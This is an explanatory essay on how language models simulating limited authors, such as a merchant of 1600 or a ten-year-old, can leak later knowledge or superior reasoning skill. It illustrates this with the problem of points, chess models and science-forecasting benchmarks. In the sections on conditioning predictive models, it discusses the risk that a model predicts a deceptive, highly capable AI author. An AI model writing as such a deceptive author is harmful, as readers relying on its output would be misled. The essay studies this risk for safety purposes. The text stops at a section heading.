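# Knowledge leakage and reasoning-skill leakage in simulated historical and lay authors

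## Two ways a simulated author can exceed the real one

A simulated author is a person, real or invented, whose writing someone asks a language model to produce, such as a merchant of 1600 or a ten-year-old. AI safety researchers are interested in these simulations because a system that writes only what a limited human would write may also be limited in the harm it can do. This requires the simulation to share the person's limits, and it may not. Knowledge leakage occurs when the simulated author uses a fact that the real person could not have known. Skill leakage occurs when the simulated author reasons, calculates or organizes an argument better than the real person could, whatever facts it uses. Researchers disagree about which of the two does more to break the limit, and the disagreement depends on how a language model is able to imitate anyone.

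### Prediction and conditioning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. In pretraining, the long first stage of its training, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really does come next gets a higher probability. To write, the program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of small steps (the vertical bar means "given"):

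P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Conditioning a predictive model means steering it, by a prompt or further training, toward the text a chosen author would write. Prompting is the simplest case. The prompt fixes the opening tokens, and the probability of every later token depends on them.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, built a safety proposal on this idea. They treat a language model as a predictor of the world seen through a kind of camera, the camera being the whole process by which events become writing, writing reaches the internet, and somebody collects it as training data. A prompt is then an observation. The model in effect works back from the observation to the circumstances most likely to have produced it, and forward from those circumstances to the next words. If the circumstance of interest is who is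 writing, the idea comes to this:

P(text | prompt) = sum over authors a of P(a | prompt) × P(text | a, prompt)

A prompt that opens like a letter headed "Venice, 1600" could come from a real letter of that year, a modern historical novel, or a classroom exercise in which students pretend to be Venetians. The continuation draws on all of these according to their weight. The formula should not be read as a description of how the model works internally. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers where Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues also posted their text, a reader doubted that models carry out any such backward inference, and a co-author replied that it was only a conceptual handle.

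One limit of the method that matters a good deal for historical authors is that a user can condition only on observations, not on facts. The user can supply a page dated 1600 but cannot make the year 1600. Hubinger and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to get predictions of the future. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, tended to use "today" to mean the present even when they told it to write from a later date. An associated model, asked whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, often rejected an article dated after 2022 though it had accepted the same article with an earlier date. The results were erratic (one article could fail with a date of 2050 and pass again with a date of 2100), and Hubinger and colleagues drew only the weak conclusion that the model took text about the future for fiction.

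### Why predict a person with limits

Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model will predict the wrong author. In their example, an exceptionally strong chess game was most likely played by two exceptional humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer in 2022. The same shift may happen with writing. Someone who prompts for a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe is requesting a document that humans are very unlikely to produce soon, so the model may put more weight on an advanced AI as the author, perhaps one with reasons to deceive. The output would then be the model's best guess at what a hostile AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues consider this dangerous even if the model is no smarter than a person, because nobody should take advice even from a human researcher who is trying hard to imitate a hostile superintelligence.

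The request itself creates the risk, as simple arithmetic shows. Let p be the probability the model assigns to a deceptive and very capable AI already existing, and q the probability that humans alone would produce the text in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues assume that such an AI could fake any observation, so the text is close to certain if the AI exists. The odds of an AI author against a human one are then roughly p to q. To use invented figures, if p is one in a thousand and q is one in ten thousand, the AI is ten times as likely. If the request is for something that humans write half the time, the human is about 500 times as likely.

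This is why they say to predict humans and not AIs, and why they list an option called "ask for less". Under this option, the user accepts that it is unsafe to elicit anything beyond what a human would probably produce, and stays within that limit. Even then, they advise writing a series of increasingly improbable prompts, measuring the model's performance on each, and stopping where performance stops improving, because an even less probable prompt would add risk without improving performance. They hope careful conditioning can raise the safe limit from what the median human could do to the best that any conceivable group of humans could do. Beyond that point, a good predictor will attribute the text to an AI almost regardless of the prompt.

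Hubinger and colleagues also consider having the model predict the past, which developers can do in two ways. They can train the model only on text from before some date, which returns the probability p to what it would have been at that date, but they lose a great deal of training data and many useful prompts. Or they can train on everything and then condition on an earlier time. Hubinger and colleagues call this second version very promising if the model generalizes well, since the prompts could describe long stretches of history in which nobody builds an AI. But the model has learned what really happened. If a user describes a nuclear war in 2020 to a model trained on text up to 2022, the continuation may treat the war as fiction, or as a sign that something has tampered with the record. Training only on old text avoids that conflict, though Hubinger and colleagues point out that even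 such a model might still learn one later fact, that it exists. They also like predicting the past because a prediction about it cannot cause the event it predicts, as a published forecast of a fall in share prices can.

All of this aims to keep AIs out of the predicted world. A capability bound goes further by limiting what the simulation can accomplish to the abilities of the person simulated, so that a simulated ten-year-old should do no better than a real one. This bound does not follow from the rest of the proposal, though it is tempting because it looks like "ask for less" with the amount specified. Removing AIs from the world does not make the remaining humans less able, so it does not rule out a human author of 1600 with a modern grasp of probability.

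The way models work doesn't guarantee this bound either. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a capable language model has to represent much of the world, not just a single writer at a time, because what people write depends on their surroundings. The model therefore still has the later facts and the adult competence while it writes as the child. They stay out of the text only if the model predicts the child's limits, including wrong sums and missed inferences as well as misspellings. If it instead predicts a precocious child from a novel, the text can show as much ability as that character has.

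### The interrupted game

The problem of points, an old gambling puzzle, lets us see the two leaks separately. Two players have equal chances in every round. Each puts in 40 ducats, and the first to win five rounds takes all 80. The problem is how they should divide the money if the game is interrupted when the score is 3 to 2.

Pacioli, in *Summa de Arithmetica Geometria Proportioni et Proportionalita*, printed at Venice in 1494, divided such a stake in proportion to the points already won. The leader here would get 3/5 of 80, or 48 ducats. Pacioli's own example was a ball game played to 60, at ten points a goal, for a stake of 10 ducats. With the score at 50 to 20, he awarded the sides 7 1/7 and 2 6/7 ducats. He likened the players to partners in a trading company, who share the profit according to what each put in. The result does not depend on the number of points needed to win. If the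 sides in his ball game were equally matched, the one behind had a 1 in 16 chance of winning, because it needed four goals in a row, and the leader's position was worth 9 3/8 ducats.

The modern solution counts the ways the remaining rounds could go. At 3 to 2, the leader needs two more wins and the opponent needs three, so four more rounds are certain to decide the game. Four rounds can go in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely ways. (Some of these include rounds played after one player has already won, which keeps the cases equally likely and doesn't change the winner.) The leader takes the stake in every case with at least two wins for the leader. Six cases have exactly two, four have three and one has four, for a total of 11, so the leader's share is 11/16 of the 80 ducats, or 55.

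Pierre de Fermat counted cases in this way in his 1654 correspondence with Blaise Pascal. Pascal preferred to work backward from positions whose value is obvious. At 4 to 4 or 3 to 3, each player has a claim to 40. At 4 to 3, the next round leaves the leader with either 80 or 40, so the position is worth the average, 60. At 4 to 2, it leaves the leader with either 80 or the 4 to 3 position, worth 60, so the average is 70. At 3 to 2, it leaves the leader with either the 4 to 2 position, worth 70, or a tie, worth 40, so the average is 55.

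If a language model answering as an author of 1600 gives 55 and cites Pascal, the simulated author has leaked knowledge, since Pascal was not yet born. If the text lists the 16 continuations, arrives at 55 and cites nobody, every fact in it was available in 1600, and the author appears to have leaked skill. That label is debatable, because listing equally likely cases is also something a teacher can pass on. The two leaks can occur separately or together, and they can also occur when the simulated author is not historical. The table includes a ten-year-old who reads a passage about a lighthouse and answers questions on it.

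| Knowledge leak | Skill leak | Author of 1600 dividing 80 ducats | Ten-year-old taking a reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Shares by rounds won and gives the leader 48 | Finds what the passage states, misses what it implies |
| Yes | No | Quotes Pascal's 55, but goes back to sharing by rounds won when the score changes | Adds university optics to an answer, still misses what the passage implies |
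| No | Yes | Lists the 16 continuations and gives 55, citing nobody | Keeps to the passage, but draws an inference that few ten-year-olds would draw |
| Yes | Yes | Cites Pascal and solves the game for three players too | Adds the optics and draws the inference |

It is harder to judge what the child could have known than what the author of 1600 could have known. The author could not have known about Pascal, who was not yet born, but some ten-year-old has heard of almost anything. For a child, "could not have known" therefore has to mean something like "is unlikely to have come across at that age". A reading test supplies most of the facts it asks about, so a simulated pupil who scores too high on one has probably benefited more from an adult's ability to draw inferences than from an adult's knowledge.

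### What an author of 1600 could have worked out

The word "appears" in the case of the uncited 55 needs some defense, because it depends on whether people before Pascal could solve this problem. The printed record suggests that they could not. Meusnier, in *Le problème des partis bouge... de plus en plus*, lists a series of more or less unsatisfactory solutions from Pacioli in 1494 to Forestani in 1603. Several of these writers saw what was wrong with Pacioli's rule. According to the short biography *Fra Luca del Borgo, Pacioli*, Cardano gave a section of *Practica arithmetice et mensurandi singularis* (1539) to Pacioli's error and thought the rule ridiculous. Tartaglia noticed in 1556 that it gives the entire stake to whoever wins the first round if the game stops there, but his own replacement was faulty, and he doubted that any division would keep the players from going to court. Some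 historians have credited Peverone with nearly solving the problem. The modern translator of his *Due brevi e facili trattati, il primo di Arithmetica, l'altro di Geometria* (1558) disagrees, and finds that Peverone took the problems from Cardano without acknowledgment and added nothing.

Filippo Calandri, a contemporary of Pacioli whose manuscript Meusnier translates, came closer to the right question by considering what remained to be played. In one of his problems, a ball game to six chases stops at 4 to 3 when the ball bursts, so the players need two and three more, as in the game for 80 ducats. Calandri divided the money in inverse proportion to these numbers, 3 to 2, which gave the leader 72 of 120 soldi. Counting cases gives the leader 82½. Calandri added that, because this was a game of fortune, he would not vouch for the precise truth of the result.

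Calandri's rule also shows a weakness in the example. At 3 to 2 in a game to five, it gives the leader 48 ducats, the same as Pacioli's, so a reader can't tell from an answer of 48 whether the simulated author used the points already won or the points still needed. At 4 to 2, the leader gets 53⅓ ducats by Pacioli's rule, 60 by Calandri's and 70 by counting, so the answer would distinguish the methods.

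Two anonymous Italian manuscripts from around 1400 to 1450 contain correct divisions of the stakes. Scientific American's *How a Renaissance gambling dispute spawned probability theory* says the puzzle stumped mathematicians for more than 150 years, which would be reasonable if only the printed books existed. In the earlier manuscript, two men each stake a ducat on chess, the first to win three games takes both ducats, and one man leads 2 to 0. The writer calls the value of the first win *c*, for *cosa* or "thing", sets up an equation and finds that *c* is 3/8 of a ducat, so the leader has earned 3/4 of the opponent's ducat. Pascal's method gives the same result. Blavatskyy (2024), in *A XIVth century approach to the points problem*, compares the procedure to a "direct rule" that Leonardo of Pisa (Fibonacci) had described in 1202. The manuscript's writer could not carry the method further,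 and a second problem, played to four wins, breaks off in a sum that Meusnier finds incomprehensible.

The other manuscript, now in the Vatican, is more impressive. In its problem, three players play to three wins and stop at 2, 1 and 0. Its author starts from the position nearest the end, 2, 2 and 1, averages what each player would have after each possible next round, and works back to shares of 19/27, 6/27 and 2/27. Blavatskyy (2023), in *Backward induction and expected value calculations*, finds this close to Pascal's train of thought. The manuscript's author knew the method's value and told the reader to keep these "secret questions" out of general circulation. Nobody seems to have printed them. *The Division of Stakes or The Problem of Points*, a historical overview, cautions that unpublished manuscripts are no evidence that a wider public knew the problem.

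So a person could work out the answer of 55 ducats two centuries before 1600, but nearly everyone alive in 1600 probably could not. An uncited 55 is strong evidence of a skill leak if it comes from a simulated shopkeeper, and weaker evidence if it comes from a simulated master of one of the commercial arithmetic schools. A bound that specifies only the year doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

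Researchers can measure the limits of living people directly. In *Game interrupted*, Almy and Krueger (2013) asked students and other volunteers to divide the stakes in 15 unfinished coin-tossing games, each played to six wins for 20 dollars, and analyzed the answers of 222 of them. For 81 percent, the best-fitting rule was forward-looking, meaning that it used the wins each player still needed, either through Pascal's probability or through the simple ratio that Calandri had used. In Krueger's earlier experiments, most undergraduates had sided with Pacioli. Wording accounted for part of the difference. By one measure of fit, forward-looking rules did best for 90 percent of participants when the description gave the wins each player still needed, and for 67 percent when it gave the wins each already had. The participants were born three centuries after Pascal, so their answers can't establish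 how anyone in 1600 would have reasoned. They do show that a real person's limit on this problem can shift with the phrasing of the question, so anyone who bases a capability limit on a real person has to decide which phrasing to use.

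## The case that leaked knowledge matters more

Cardano and Tartaglia were among the leading mathematicians of their century, but both failed to divide the stake of the interrupted game correctly. Both could solve cubic equations, which takes far more algebra than the game for 80 ducats. They lacked the idea of counting the ways the remaining rounds could go. A reader who is told this idea in one sentence can solve the problem in a few minutes.

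Cases like this suggest that what people can do depends mainly on what their society has already found out. If so, a simulated author who leaks one later result may exceed the real person's abilities by much more than one who has only the period's knowledge but reasons unusually well. Nobody seems to have argued this at length about simulated authors, so the case here is pieced together from research on scientific discovery and on AI agents (language models that use tools and work through many steps unsupervised). The case also assumes that later facts get into the text, which depends on how well a prompt can suppress them.

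### Measurements that reasoning cannot replace

A simulated author of 1600 could reason very well and still not work out the speed of light, which nobody had yet measured, but a single leaked number would give it the answer. Many questions in laboratory science also can't be settled by reasoning alone. A chemist who wants to know which additive will make a zinc battery last longer can rule out some candidates by calculation, but has to build and test batteries with the rest.

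*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents predict experimental results without running the experiments. It has 116 tasks based on real laboratory experiments, including 16 tasks from unpublished work. In one task, the agent ranks 13 versions of a chemical reaction that differ in a single ingredient by their yield. The agent has eight hours, a graphics processor and web access, but may not look up the results. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. The best of 13 agent configurations averaged 0.478 on the public tasks. Running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting instead of its medium one lengthened its runs by a median factor of 4.8 but did not raise its score. The 95 percent interval rules out a gain of more than 0.031.

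This is good evidence that longer reasoning doesn't replace a measurement, but weaker evidence that better reasoning doesn't. All the models had web access, yet the stronger ones averaged between 0.393 and 0.478 and the weaker ones between 0.227 and 0.315, so some difference in judgment or stored knowledge did help. Tu and colleagues also chose most of the public tasks partly for their difficulty, judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's pilot scores, and this probably lowered the results.

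### Einstein's missing premise

The missing item can also be an assumption. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that choosing the axioms, rather than deducing consequences from them, delayed general relativity. Zahavy starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to Maurice Solovine. It shows a jump from sense experience to axioms, followed by logical steps from the axioms to testable consequences.

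Zahavy argues by elimination that Einstein found the axioms of general relativity through abduction, the invention of an explanation for something surprising. Induction, which draws a general rule from many observations, could contribute little because Newton's theory already fitted the observations very well. Experimenters had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravitational and inertial mass are equal, and astronomers attributed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, to an unseen planet they called Vulcan. Deduction could not supply the axioms either, since it needs them as premises. In 1907 Einstein imagined that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, which led him to the principle that the local effects of gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable. Zahavy thinks that a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions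 of 1915, but that no such model could have produced those assumptions.

If that is right, a single sentence stating the principle would help a simulated physicist of 1900 more than any improvement in derivations. But the example doesn't support the claim about missing measurements, because Einstein finished the theory before Eddington measured the bending of starlight. Einstein also made the jump through his own ability, so the example favors knowledge only if language models can't make it themselves. Researchers have begun to test this by having models try to rediscover relativity from old texts.

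Zahavy's history also includes a delay that better reasoning might have prevented. By 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had listed the physical requirements for the theory and identified the right measure of curvature, the Riemann tensor. Grossmann derived from it a quantity nearly identical to the one in the final equations. They rejected this quantity because Grossmann concluded that it did not reduce to Newton's law for weak, unchanging gravity. That conclusion rested on a wrong assumption about what an unchanging field looks like, and they took two years to find the mistake. Zahavy classes this as a case of wrong axioms and sound logic, but also says that current systems could in theory catch such an error by trying different subsets of the assumptions. A simulated Einstein with only the ideas of 1913 but more reliable checking might have finished two years earlier.

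### Finding a result and using one

A society has to make a discovery only once, and everyone afterward can use it with much less effort. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI, reports an experiment that shows part of this difference. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Newer models had probably read about the method in training, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding it. Owen and Bye attribute that score mostly to memory.

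Even so, none of the models matched the paper, including Fable 5 with the full text. Using a result was easier than finding it but still took some skill. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) found the same in earlier models. Agents tried to repeat 19 successive improvements to a small language model's training speed. An agent's score was the share of the human speed-up it recovered, so if people had cut a run from ten minutes to eight and the agent cut it to nine, it scored 50 percent. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40 percent with an outline of the new code, and up to 46 percent with two further descriptions added. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted changes that it could not get to work. Similarly, a merchant of 1600 given a page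 of modern chemistry might not be able to use it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of facts with reasoning, in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They trained versions of two small models, Qwen and Llama, on worked solutions to mathematics and science problems. Separately, they had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, work through the test questions, extracted the general facts it had used, and put those facts in the small models' prompts. They checked a sample of the extracts by hand and found none that gave away an answer. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right on GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test.

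| Model | Unaided | Reasoning training | Supplied facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 35.3 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 54.5 |
| Llama | 28.1 | 39.4 | 43.6 | 54.7 |

The facts helped both models more than the training did. However, a strong reasoner had picked these facts out of everything it knew, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a few key facts may make a problem easier even for a model that already knows them. They also found that models trained only on mathematics brought up more useful facts about science, although the untrained versions knew those facts about equally well when asked directly. Part of the apparent effect of knowledge in the table is therefore due to skill at recalling relevant facts. Likewise, a leaked fact that turns up where the author needs it both supplies knowledge and shows the author what is relevant.

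### What a hint is worth in a search

An invented example shows how a few leaked words could replace decades of work. Suppose an investigator has 2^20 (1,048,576) candidate hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and each takes a day to test. Testing N candidates in random order takes (N + 1)/2 days on average, so the expected search is about 524,000 days, or more than 1,400 years. An investigator who reasons and works ten times faster would still need about 52,400 days on average, which is more than a century. An investigator who works at the original speed but has a hint that leaves only 16 candidates would need 8.5 days on average.

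Such a hint can be very short. Halving the list once takes one bit of information, so going from 2^20 candidates to 2^4 takes 16 bits, enough to pick one word from a dictionary of 65,536. A tenfold increase in speed is worth only about 3.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10). To match the hint by speed alone, the investigator would have to work about 62,000 times faster.

The example assumes that the hint is true and that the investigator understands it. A false hint wastes only 16 days. The example also favors speed, because it assumes that a faster reasoner finishes each test sooner. If the day is spent waiting for a crop to grow, faster reasoning saves no time.

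The most important assumption is that the problem has no structure for skill to exploit. All the candidates are equally likely, and a failed test rules out only the candidate tested. For example, a lock might have 20 switches, each up or down, and open only when all 20 are right. An investigator learns almost nothing from a wrong setting. But if each switch clicks when it is in the correct position, an investigator who notices the clicks can settle one switch a day, halving the number of remaining candidates each time, and open the lock in 20 days.

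| Investigator | Days with no structure | Days when each test halves the list |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 524,000 | 20 |
| Ten times faster | 52,400 | 2 |
| Hint leaving 16 candidates | about 8 | 4 |

In the right-hand column, the faster investigator beats the one with the hint. Noticing the clicks takes skill but no leaked fact, and it cuts the search from 524,000 days to 20. So the case that leaked knowledge matters more depends on how much structure real problems have and how well a good reasoner can find it before testing begins.

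### Whether good reasoners can predict results

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 17,429 questions based on 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. Each question required a model to predict whether a stated advance would happen by a given date, choose which of four approaches would achieve it, propose its own approach, or predict when the advance would appear. The study tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its main results cover advances that came after each model's training data ended.

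GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. When asked whether an advance would happen at all, it was right 49.1 percent of the time, about the same as the 50 percent expected from guessing. The six models scored between 45.3 and 52.6 percent on these questions, and answering "no" to every one would have scored 57 percent. One question asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug improves pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 incorrectly answered no, reasoning sensibly that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by that date.

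The high score on approaches is less of an exception than it looks, because multiple-choice questions give a hint like the one in the search example. Someone who knew the answer had already narrowed the possibilities to four. When GPT-5.4 had to propose an approach without options, its proposals scored 3.3 out of 10 for matching what the scientists had done, although the models' proposals generally scored higher for feasibility.

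Wu and colleagues then tested models on 500 of the advances with no search, with a web search restricted to material from before the model's training cutoff, and with an unrestricted search. For advances after the cutoff, the restricted search raised GPT-5.4's score for predicting dates by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the unrestricted search raised it by a further 0.44. Wu and colleagues call the second figure a forecasting gap. It also measures how much leaked knowledge improves the score, since the two searches differ only in access to later material. A large gap is unsurprising for dates, because a page that reports a result usually shows when it appeared.

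In the same study, GPT-5.4 was hardly better at predicting whether an advance would happen when the advance came from before its training data ended (50.3 percent) than when it came later. Many of the earlier results were presumably in its training text, yet they did not help it answer, which is a reason not to overestimate how often results leak.

### Choosing what to test

One objection is that experts use skill to choose which hypotheses to test first, so a simulated author with an expert's judgment could shorten a search without leaking any result. Wu and colleagues provide some support for this. They gave people the same evidence that the older GPT-4o had received about 100 advances in AI. People correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 73 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for GPT-4o. They correctly predicted which approach would achieve it 67 percent of the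 time, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4o. The evidence apparently contained patterns that a person could use. But many of the advances had already happened by the time people answered. They were told to skip any they recognized, though a half-remembered headline could still have helped, in which case some of their advantage also came from leaked knowledge.

Experts also seem to know when they can predict a result without running the test. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked models and human experts to predict the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts were right only about 20 percent of the time overall, and the models between 14 and 26 percent. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy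 stayed near 20 percent however predictable they judged the outcome to be. An investigator who can tell which outcomes are predictable can use the laboratory for the others. Background knowledge that experts had selected from earlier studies improved the models' accuracy by only about 3 percent on average, so knowledge that doesn't include the result itself may not help much either.

*rTaste* (2026) uses "taste" for this judgment about which experiments are worth running before the results are known. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of it on eight AI research problems. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate agent wrote the code in every run. The best human attempt used 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this ratio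 has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the skill that could leak into a simulated author is growing quickly.

The factor of 2.3 can't be compared directly with the 62,000 in the search example because the baselines differ. The search example starts from random testing, while Jaffe and Sherburn start from experts who had already ruled out nearly everything a random search would try. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems for their quick feedback. A ten-year-old or a merchant of 1600 might gain far more from the same judgment than an expert would. Nobody has measured how much more, or how much of a modern researcher's judgment would survive without the results the researcher learned it from.

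## The case that leaked reasoning skill matters more

Suppose a developer keeps every later fact out of a simulated merchant's letters. The merchant has never heard of Pascal, but checks every sum, notices when two assumptions conflict and can follow a forty-step calculation without getting lost. This merchant could still do far more than a real one, which is the simplest reason to think that leaked reasoning skill is more serious than leaked knowledge. Nobody seems to have argued this at length about simulated authors either. The closest is a 2023 debate about whether predicting a text takes more ability than writing it, and most of the other arguments below are reconstructions.

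### How many tasks each leak affects

A leaked fact usually helps with a few tasks, while better reasoning helps a little with nearly all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a real merchant could do 40 of 100 tasks. One leaked fact might make one more task possible, for a total of 41. Better reasoning that gave the merchant a one in five chance of doing each of the other 60 would add 12 on average, for a total of 52.

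This comparison understates the effect of leaked knowledge, because a modern model has later facts that are relevant to almost any task, and a prompt that fails to suppress one of them will probably fail to suppress others. The average is also the wrong measure for safety, because someone who relies on a capability bound cares most about the worst of the 100 tasks. If that task is making a poison, and the merchant lacks only the recipe, leaking that one fact does more damage than a general improvement in reasoning.

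### Facts that the user supplies

A user who wants real help has to describe the problem, and the description often contains the facts that the simulated author was supposed to lack. For example, someone who asks a simulated ten-year-old to look for flaws in a plan will paste the plan into the prompt. The quality of the answer then depends on how well the simulated child can reason about the plan, so withholding facts from the child does very little to limit the answer.

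Some test questions already have this form. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 866 questions to measure how well language models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Of these, 78 give some information and ask for a conclusion, mostly in the style of period textbooks on subjects such as mathematics, grammar and engineering. An invented example is to find the cost of 7 yards of cloth at 3 shillings and 8 pence a yard. With 12 pence to the shilling and 20 shillings to the pound, the answer is 1 pound, 5 shillings and 8 pence. Knowing later facts doesn't help, so any advantage a modern model has over a Victorian shop assistant must come from skill. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96 percent on a group that combines these questions with questions of fact and questions that nobody could have answered at the time. Nobody has measured how people do on them, so the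 size of the advantage is unknown.

The argument works better for the child than for the merchant. An adult can hand a real child any document, so a prompt that includes one is still believable, but a letter headed "Venice, 1600" that quotes a zinc battery data sheet isn't. Given that letter, the model will probably put more weight on a modern author, who has both modern knowledge and modern skill, so supplying modern facts to a historical author weakens the conditioning meant to limit both.

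The user also has to know which facts matter. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a stronger model had to pick out the facts that helped the small models. A user who is stuck on a problem often can't pick them out, so withholding facts from the simulated author still limits what this user gets.

### Deriving what was withheld

A good reasoner can work out some of the withheld facts. Mathematics is the clearest case, since the fair division of the 80 ducats follows from arithmetic that any merchant knew. A model can also combine facts that no single author knew all of.

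In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with a network of facts about fictional people and places, so their model, GPT-2, could not already have learned them. They divided the facts among simulated experts and trained the model on paragraphs each expert produced. Some test questions require facts from two different experts. For example, one expert might know the town where a painter was born, and another might know which river runs through that town. Neither can name the river at the painter's birthplace, but a model that has learned both facts may be able to. Abreu and colleagues expect the model to combine facts this way when the experts are varied enough and combining facts is simpler for the model than memorizing every pair.

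In another of their experiments, each expert had only a fifth of the facts right, and the experts' mistakes were independent. A model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly, because only the right answers agreed with one another. A simulated author from 1600 could therefore know more than anyone alive then, even if the model had never seen a later text.

A simulated author cannot derive facts that depend on observations nobody had yet made, such as the speed of light or the winner of a battle fought in 1643. Withholding facts should therefore limit the author much more effectively in chemistry than in mathematics.

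### Predicting a text and writing it

The case so far has assumed that the model has more skill than the author it predicts. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, explains why it might, in reply to people who think a model trained on human writing cannot become more capable than the humans who wrote it. One commenter reported hearing this view from skilled engineers at Google.

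Yudkowsky's first example is a line of text that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. A writer who picks 89 and 97 needs one multiplication to get 8,633. The predictor sees 8,633 first and has to work out that 89 comes next. If it tries dividing by each prime in order, it succeeds on the 24th division. Much larger primes are still easy to multiply, but factoring their product becomes impractical.

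Ordinary writing has the same asymmetry. A predictor has to guess the result of an experiment that the scientist only had to report. An author may spend hours on a passage that the model must predict in a fixed number of steps per word. Yudkowsky applies this to mistakes too. Training rewards a model for predicting human errors, not for being prone to them, just as an actress can predict and perform a person's mistakes without being equally error-prone. On this view, a model that simulates a ten-year-old perfectly is much more capable than a ten-year-old, and better training widens the gap.

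Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a task's difficulty is weak evidence of how a system with limited resources will approach it. Kulveit divided mistakes into systematic and random ones. The easiest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to run the process that causes it. If a child always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, for instance, a predictor can do the same and get 45 for 52 minus 17, without needing to know that the answer is 35. Kulveit thought it unrealistic to imagine a mind that could predict random mistakes, which are like lottery numbers.

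Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, agreed that predictors could eventually become much smarter than people, but asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say or *via* predicting it. He suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of the outcome of a news story with its prediction of a person reasoning step by step about that outcome. If the second gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought. He thought that each approach would do better in some ways, and that the balance would remain an empirical question until well after AI had transformed the economy.

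If the useful thinking happens in the simulated person's written steps, then choosing a less able person should produce less able answers, and the bound has some effect. If the thinking happens elsewhere in the model, the choice of person affects only what the model writes down.

Christiano also gave an example of why the difficulty of perfect prediction proves little about a predictor's actual ability. In a version of rock paper scissors, a player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move before choosing. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player who wins a third of the time has shown no ability to break it.

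### What chess models show

Another commenter, titotal, expected a model trained only on human chess games to play like a human and lose badly to Stockfish, a leading chess program. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training games named the winner first, a good enough predictor could play better than any human when the prompt said that White wins.

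In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler way to get stronger play from such a model. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, and varied the temperature, which controls how a program chooses among possible continuations. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each continuation with the probability the model assigns it. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable one. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500 when the temperature was near zero. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players, probably because their moves were less varied.

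Zhang and colleagues also proved that a model which perfectly reproduces its authors' average behavior cannot beat the best of them at a temperature of 1. If *k* authors contribute equally and author *i* would score Rᵢ on average, the model's score is

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

and an average cannot exceed its largest term. The proof assumes that every author is equally likely to have written about every situation, so it doesn't cover experts who mostly write about what they know.

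Lowering the temperature removes this limit. Suppose many players each choose the best move 40 percent of the time and each of six worse moves 10 percent of the time. A model of these players chooses the best move 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost always at a temperature near zero. In the real model trained on players rated up to 1000, the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose much less, from 22.6 to 29.6 percent.

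Temperature also matters for simulated authors. Hubinger and colleagues produced several of the sample texts in their proposal at a temperature of zero, where a simulated author may make fewer slips than any real one. But sampling at temperature zero cancels only mistakes that differ from person to person. If most merchants of 1600 would have used Pacioli's rule, the most probable answer to the interrupted game is still 48 ducats. Zhang and colleagues say that their result is not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

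### Ability held and ability shown

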